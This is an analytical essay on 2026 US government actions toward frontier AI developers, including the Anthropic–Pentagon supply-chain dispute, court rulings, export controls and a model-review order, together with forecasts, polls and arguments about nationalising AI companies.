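At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could have been justified, because one implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the other that they could not do without it.

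Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun removing Claude.

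The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. It mainly used its power as a buyer, punishing Anthropic by ending its own purchases and trying to make other customers do the same. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This was not a takeover, because Anthropic could still decide what it built and sold.

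The department could drop Anthropic because it had alternatives, as Hegseth pointed out at the meeting. Britain could likewise risk disrupting Power Jets because other companies made jet engines. A government with only one capable AI supplier would have a stronger reason to compel it to cooperate and a much weaker reason to ban it.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. To prevent these uses, it relied on existing law and technical safeguards. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and have security-cleared employees involved. After criticism, it said in early March that it had added an explicit ban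 on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked, and Anthropic publicly apologized for it. His criticism had some basis, because a limit that refers to existing law can weaken when the law changes. But OpenAI's approach also had an advantage, because a company that runs its own safety software may be able to see how the department uses its model and stop prohibited uses. Anthropic, whose restrictions were purely contractual, could do neither.

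OpenAI's deal also makes the government's case against Anthropic harder to accept. Officials said they feared Anthropic might interfere with its model during a military operation, yet the department signed with OpenAI, which appears to have kept more technical influence over its models than Anthropic had over Claude. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, in which case the dispute was at least as much about Anthropic's attitude as about its technology.

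### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The President's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under a law from 2010 | The exclusion of Claude under a law from 2018 |
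| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The government won, 2–1 |

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after the bans. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's statements to the press and an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation.

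In California, Judge Rita Lin found almost no evidence for the technical part of this argument. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not access, alter or shut it down, and the department tested every new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining reason for the bans was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin concluded came from the company's public criticism of the government. She ruled that the bans were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they were imposed.

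Officials' behaviour supported Lin's position. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, the White House discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using the model. Lin did accept that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

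The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, deferred much more to the government's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over what the law means by a supply chain risk.

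The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. But the judges also disagreed about how far a court should examine a defence secretary's distrust of a supplier. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model for hidden behaviour, so trust in its maker is a legitimate concern. However, an official can claim to distrust any company that argues with him, and a court that never asks for his reasons cannot tell whether he is acting out of caution or punishing the company.

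On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

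### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

Mythos worried officials because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials.

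The industry had already softened the plan. According to Lawfare, officials cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser. The earlier draft had a 90-day access period. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, and the final order stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

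Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Earlier that week, the company had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the more powerful Mythos 5. The directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer but said it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter.

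Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access the next day, nineteen days after losing it. The government had taken a leading product off the market and obtained changes to it without buying anything, paying anything or sending anyone to run the company.

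Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first give the models only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to making such a process the "long-term default". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

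### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law, because the export controls had shown what could happen to a company that displeased the government, leaving OpenAI little real choice when officials made their request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but some writers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order set up an involuntary approval system. The Foundation was not neutral either, since it had already supported Anthropic in court.

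In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would discourage free speech and innovation. The order's formal terms support the denial, since the framework is voluntary and the order creates no penalties.

The Center overstates the conflict when it calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. The clause against licensing limits only the section that contains it, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department was using. This weakens the accusation that the government broke its own rule, but it also means the rule gives developers little protection.

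The release of GPT-5.6 came close to licensing, if licensing means that a company may act only with prior permission. OpenAI wanted to launch, waited because officials asked it to, and went ahead once they agreed. It is less clear that every developer now has to do the same. The best test would come if a company released a covered model against the government's wishes. If the company suffered no consequences, the system would be as voluntary as the White House maintains.

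The framework's secrecy makes the question harder to settle. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not plan to publish it. Officials explained it only to invited companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the framework.

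In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Keeping the tests classified is defensible because publishing them could show attackers what to look for, but that is a much weaker reason for hiding which companies take part or what legal authority the government is using.

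The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission before release. The European Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Because the rules are published, a company can find out what the law demands before it builds anything, which American developers outside the framework could not do.

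### Proposals for public ownership

US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies, and members of the Trump administration talked in mid-2026 about the government taking stakes. Neither the proposal nor the talks had led to a publicly announced US government stake in a frontier developer by early December.

A 50% stake with ordinary voting rights would almost certainly be a takeover. The government could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could choose the directors with the support of a few other shareholders. The same shares without votes would give the public half the profits and leave the managers in charge. Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $875 billion at the end of its first day of trading. A government that took the shares without paying would therefore face a very large claim for compensation, unless it persuaded the courts that it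 was collecting a tax.

The administration's stake in Intel was easier to arrange because the government had already promised Intel billions of dollars in grants and could ask for shares in return. Frontier AI developers had received no comparable grants, so officials seeking a stake in them would have needed to offer something else, such as contracts, loans or help with electricity supplies, or to threaten something worse than giving up shares.

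The US government can also take money from the industry without owning any of it. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. The arrangement gives the government no say in how either company is run.

### Who pays for the data centres

Ellul expected the state to take over a technique once it became too expensive for private owners. AI is a good test of this because its costs have risen so fast. In February 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Using the middle of each range, the total was about $505 billion, more than fourteen times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Much of that was for AI data centres, though some was for warehouses and other equipment.

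The three companies could pay for most of their data centres out of what they earned from advertising, shopping and cloud computing. They also found ways to share the cost. In October 2025 Meta put a huge data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture, 80% owned by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages, and agreed to rent the buildings. The project's financing came to about $27 billion. Ellul had doubted that French farmers could share the cost of a threshing machine, and he seems to have been wrong about much larger sums too.

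OpenAI is a harder case because it had no older business to fund its spending. In early November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. He expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the average yearly commitment was nearly nine times that.

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing for data centres cheaper. She withdrew the suggestion within hours. Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and Sacks, then the President's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers, and that others would replace any that failed.

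This partly supports Ellul. A company facing enormous costs sought help from the state, as he would have predicted. But it asked for a guarantee, much as nuclear companies had asked for limits on their liability, and it would have kept control of the data centres. The government's refusal also fits the argument about rival suppliers better than Ellul's, because a government can much more easily let a company fail when four others can do similar work.

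Governments have helped pay for advanced AI without taking it over. US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment immediately, which lowers their tax bills when they build. Foreign states have also invested in AI companies. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI. Both hold minority stakes, and neither state directs the company it invested in.

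### China

China's government has relied less on public confrontation. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their systems, which amounts to licensing. State bodies also invest directly in developers. In March 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu each invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer. The size of such holdings, like that of the state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, is a poor guide to the state's influence, because Chinese companies have other reasons to listen to officials.

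The Chinese government has also tried to keep skilled people and companies in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The Information reported around the same time that some employees of DeepSeek, a private company, had to hand over their passports.

These limits matter for the theory of the obsolescing bargain because a government that stops skilled staff from leaving removes much of a firm's protection without buying any shares. Britain's labour controls similarly kept Power Jets' engineers at work, though Britain, unlike China, was at war.

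China claimed the right to decide who could own and run the AI company Manus even after it had moved abroad, though the Chinese government never owned or ran it. Chinese engineers founded Manus, which makes software that carries out tasks for its users, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

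China has been much more relaxed about letting models themselves leave the country. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and other Chinese developers have released models similarly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the company loses control of them. The Chinese and US governments cannot recall every copy either.

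Published models resemble the encryption program PGP in this respect, but almost any computer could run PGP, while the largest AI models need expensive chips. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. A government could, for example, restrict chip sales or stop a company from publishing its next model. American officials were evidently considering the problem, because sources told Axios that open models came up when the White House briefed companies on its framework in August.

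### What a record this short can show

Nearly everything the US government did to AI developers in this record happened between February and October 2026 and involved one administration and mostly one company. The June export controls may have been harsher because of the February quarrel, and OpenAI probably agreed to delay GPT-5.6 partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. These events are therefore closer to one observation than to several, and they are weak evidence of how another president would treat another developer.

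The absence of a takeover so far is also weak evidence that none will come, because a short record could miss a slow takeover or end just before a sudden one. The British Post Office began studying whether it could run the telegraphs in 1865 and took them over in 1870. A year or two after the study began, the telegraphs were still in private hands. The United States took over its telephones fifteen months after entering the First World War, and only a few weeks after a strike threat.

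The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is evidence against claims that a government takeover must happen at once. Claude was already in use on classified military systems when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government could have tried to compel the company under an existing law. Instead, it banned Claude, kept negotiating, and within two months was discussing how to use Anthropic's next model. In this case, military usefulness and an open dispute over control were not enough to produce a takeover while other companies were willing to supply the same thing.

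## Arguments and forecasts about nationalising AI

People were predicting a government takeover of AI well before Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that by 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether the country needed a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected some form of that project to exist by 2027 or 2028. His two main reasons were that private labs could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies and that no government would leave a start-up in charge of a technology that might decide a war.

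Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that officials would seek a larger government role in AI. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in February 2026 the Secretary of War threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models. But no government programme to build AGI existed by early December 2026, with up to two years left before Aschenbrenner's deadline. The closest equivalent was President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025, which gives scientists an AI platform for research and leaves companies to develop their own models.

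Aschenbrenner's precedents do not fully support his forecast. The Manhattan Project began before there was a private nuclear industry to take over. He also pointed to early 2020, when governments went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down their economies within weeks. That shows how fast a government can act, but the United States then got its vaccines by contract from private companies. His forecast could come true through a similar arrangement, without a takeover, because he allowed that the AI project could be a joint venture in which AI companies worked much as defence contractors do.

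### Control lever by lever

The soft nationalisation argument, also from 2024, was partly a reply to Aschenbrenner. Its proponents thought a single government project unlikely because private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry, which employed tens of thousands of people. They expected officials to use one power after another as their worries grew, and to buy or seize the companies only as a last resort.

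They listed thirteen groups of powers, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, might range from reports on a company's customers to government inspectors working permanently inside the company. Limits on customers might range from identity checks to a state agency acting as the only distributor.

This describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. The US government influenced who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without taking a stake in either company. But its control did not grow steadily. The Commerce Department soon lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, and the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by trying to do without the company.

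The historical evidence is mixed on whether small government powers lead to large ones. Britain's control of telephones grew in steps, from licences to ownership. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors in private power stations for decades, yet the stations remain private. In 1918 the US government took over the country's telephones in one step.

One precedent on the list, the 2008 case of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was itself a takeover. Federal regulators took control of both companies and replaced their chief executives, while private shareholders kept their shares. It would be misleading to call the same treatment of an AI company an alternative to nationalisation.

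### Does every strategic technology end under state authority?

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments have brought every technology that greatly affects state power under their authority for national security uses, whoever developed it. He cites four precedents.

| Technology | What Grogan gets right | What his account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The US government controlled it from the start | Congress later let private companies own reactors and fuel |
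| Space launch | State programmes came before private ones, which need licences | The US armed forces now depend heavily on one private company |
| Telecommunications | Private firms built networks, and governments later regulated them and demanded access | Britain and the United States both took over telephones, and both later returned them to private owners |
| Cryptography | The US government treated encryption as a weapon and lost the fight to control it | The Clipper chip, its best-known scheme for access, was voluntary |

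He describes only regulation and surveillance of telecommunications, although that industry would have been his best evidence for a takeover. Nuclear power and space launch moved from state towards private ownership.

Grogan concedes that the US government lost the fight over encryption, but says it had first established a principle that the state must have access. This principle is hard to test if it can stand even when the government loses. He also says he means control of strategic applications, not ownership of the technology. Every government decides what its own soldiers and spies may use, so on that reading his claim is nearly always true and doesn't help much in predicting who will own or run AI companies.

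Grogan's more specific predictions have been less accurate. He called the exclusion of companies that could not meet national security requirements "structural and permanent", and gave Anthropic as his main example. Within two months the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's designation of the company remained in force. Grogan also thought Anthropic was too dependent on outside money to be a reliable supplier, but it sold shares to the public in November.

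He is more persuasive about why a government might not need a takeover. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can run the model on its own computers, retrain it on secret data and ignore the developer's usage policy. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. Published weights would have settled much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but rival governments can download them too. The agency would also still need someone to build newer models.

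### What a joint project would need

The Cambridge researcher Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), considers nationalisation or a wholly state-run project "very unlikely". Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition, and US officials have little recent experience running large industries. Belfield adds that the government would want the companies to cooperate willingly.

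He is too quick to call large nationalisations a thing of the past. Besides the mortgage companies, the US government took over General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis. But those companies were failing, so the examples are weak evidence of what the government would do with a healthy AI developer.

Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He ranks it against the alternatives on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

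| Criterion | Private project | US national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He presents these judgments as his own contribution to an unsettled debate. He ranks the allied project first on five criteria and last on whether anyone could set it up.

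Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would help to supply the chips, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and countries such as France and Canada would provide electricity. The partners would begin with a pilot and add funding depending on its results. They would then bring in the remaining private projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

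Companies would also join willingly only if they could profit. But they may not need the states' money. Belfield noted in 2024 that some of the world's biggest companies had capital budgets of $20–30 billion a year, and Amazon planned to spend several times that in 2026.

His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and Lockheed Martin. He puts its initial research cost at $400 billion, though most of that sum was for buying the aircraft. The programme shows that allies will share the cost of a secret and expensive technology. It also shows that the United States has the final say, since in 2019 it expelled Turkey, a partner, for buying Russian air defences.

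### Public agencies if the market fails

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that if the two companies fail, Congress should turn their research teams into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. They think the companies may never make enough money to satisfy investors, because new models are expensive and go out of date within months, while competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

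Schneier and Sanders's condition had not been met by early December. Anthropic's share price was volatile after the company went public in November, but investors had clearly not rejected it. A high share price does not prove that a company will make lasting profits, so Schneier and Sanders could still be right.

Supporters of nationalising AI cite American successes in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The telecommunications record is mixed, since AT&T, a private company, produced many of the most important inventions in its own laboratories, including the transistor. Rescues of failing firms are a better precedent. Governments have often taken over a strategic firm to avoid losing it, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce and France did with Bull.

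Keeping the staff would be harder. Schneier and Sanders propose paying researchers civil service salaries and letting those who are dissatisfied leave. Power Jets lost Whittle and other key staff soon after it was nationalised. AI researchers would have better alternatives than Power Jets' staff did, because Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising revenue even if specialised AI companies fail.

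Their argument also contains a tension. If free models are nearly as good, the public would lose little when OpenAI or Anthropic closed, and the government could build on the free ones. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an earlier essay on Schneier's website, favoured competing with the private companies through a public alternative, which would require no takeover.

*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that the public should own AI because it was built from humanity's collective work, and that any bailout should come with nationalisation. *Jacobin* also published a reply, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that employers want AI to make labour cheaper and that public ownership would not change that. Ellul made much the same point about nationalised factories.

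### Can private owners keep a dangerous weapon?

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation without waiting for a market failure. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But he also suspects that the industry uses such warnings to inflate its share prices, and warnings that are mostly marketing would be poor evidence that AI is a weapon.

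Nuclear weapons support part of his case, but governments could keep them separate from private power stations. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, because a model that can write software can often attack it too. This strengthens the argument for government control, but it also means that a government that kept the model to itself would deprive everyone else of a useful product.

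In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman says the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Act is a poor tool for this because it no longer lets the government requisition property. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder plan, a 50% public stake, but Reason (2026) argues that taking the stock would violate the Constitution's takings clause.

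Ackerman admits that he had not known how much France paid for its nationalisations in the 1980s. The French left had planned to pay less, but the government had to offer shareholders more after the Constitutional Council blocked the first nationalisation law in January 1982, partly because the compensation was too low.

Ackerman objects that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state, but his proposal to seize them under a defence law would put their models directly under the President. The Pentagon threatened to use that law in February to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

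### The case against government control

In a commentary for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that government ownership would slow innovation, reward politically connected companies and threaten free speech. He objects to government stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected airlines from competition at passengers' expense, and he helped to abolish it. This is good evidence about regulators, but the airlines were private throughout, so it counts more against a permanent system of approvals for new AI models than against a takeover. It may also count against Thierer's own alternative, depending on how general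 its regulation is.

Wallsten's finding that state telephone monopolies supplied fewer telephones would have been better evidence for Thierer's argument. Thierer also credits the internet's success to entrepreneurs who needed no permission, but this leaves out the government money that built the early networks and the rules that stopped AT&T from dominating online services. France's state-run nuclear programme is another exception to his argument.

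Thierer warns that officials who own part of an AI company could influence what its models tell people. His own evidence suggests that they could do so without owning it, since he describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened the licences of private broadcasters over their coverage of a war. Ownership would probably make such pressure easier to apply and harder to detect.

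Advocates of public ownership reply that private control of information is dangerous too. A non-voting state stake might address both concerns, since it would share the profits without giving officials a say. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks opposed government stakes while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea, so the dispute does not follow party lines.

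### One project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the non-profit research group Forethought, leans against merging the Western projects on the grounds that a merger would concentrate power. Forethought was less confident about the effects on racing and security. A merger would end the race between the Western projects, but it might alarm China and intensify the race with it. A single project might be better protected from spies, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought could not tell which of these effects would be larger.

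*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from soldiers and officials, and many coups fail because these people refuse. A leader with sole access to very capable AI could replace them with systems that obey. The head of a company might attempt this as well as the head of a government, so private ownership alone does not prevent it.

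A simple example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the people in charge of any one project would try to seize power with it. With one project the chance of an attempt is 5%. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

One project is much safer than five if any attempt would succeed, but five may be safer if the other four could usually stop it. Forethought puts more weight on rivals' ability to check one another. Belfield hopes that allied governments could check one another inside a single project, but Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme suggests that the leading government could remove a partner that got in its way.

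### What forecasters expect

IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts of whether a government-led project would build and acquire a very advanced AI system, called AIR-10. The average probability was 28% among forecasters and 40% among subject experts. Participants gave 14% to a consortium led by the government, but only 4% to a nationalised company and 3% to legal compulsion of a private company, so most of the government involvement they expected was not a takeover. They were very unsure, with 90% confidence intervals that ran on average from 11% to 61%.

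Public forecasting sites have asked more directly about control, with different wording each time. The question with the most participants, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), had 82 forecasters. Octagon AI tracks a similar contract on Kalshi, where traders bet real money. Manifold uses play money, and its questions include *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*

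| Source | What would have to happen | Date of figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | November 2025 | 20% |
| Octagon AI, on Kalshi | It takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 | June 2026 | 40% |
| Manifold | Any frontier AI company undergoes "hard nationalization" by 2030 | September 2025 | 47% |
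| Manifold | Any frontier AI company undergoes "soft nationalization" by 2030 | September 2025 | 78% |
| Manifold | The US government takes "functional control" of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% |

Kalshi's figure is twice that of Metaculus, and the extra year explains only part of the gap. If the risk were the same every year, a 20% chance before 2029 would imply about 26% before 2030. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came between the two forecasts and may account for some of the rest. But Kalshi's price was not very informative. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later without any obvious news.

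The forecast for soft nationalisation on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) was 75%, but it came from only three forecasters.

The wording of a forecasting question matters as much as the number of people who answer it. The question about Anthropic counts government power to override the company's leaders on the "deployment of AI models". The Commerce Department arguably had that power in June 2026, although Anthropic remained private and ran itself. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes relationships like those the government has with military contractors, but would count a new government laboratory that became the country's best. Neither question measures takeovers specifically, and averaging their answers would hide the difference in what they count.

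Company leaders who forecast nationalisation have a stake in whether it happens. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes the head of Palantir, a military contractor, warning that AI companies risked nationalisation if they took people's jobs and let down the armed forces. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, but that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

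### What voters say they want

A Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults in June 2026 found that 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big*. Support was 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders, TechRadar reports. Sampling error for a survey of this size is normally only about two points. The larger uncertainty is what people thought they were supporting. A fund that shares out profits is popular for reasons that have little to do with who should run an AI company, and respondents were not asked to weigh the likely costs.

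People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) comes closer to measuring support for a takeover. In its poll, many more Democratic voters supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI. However, the poll included only Democratic voters, and an advocate of public ownership commissioned it.

Distrust of technology companies has grown. In June 2026, 52% of voters said Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. But distrust of private owners may not produce lasting support for government ownership. The US government's takeover of the telephone system had overwhelming support in the House in 1918 and almost no defenders a year later.
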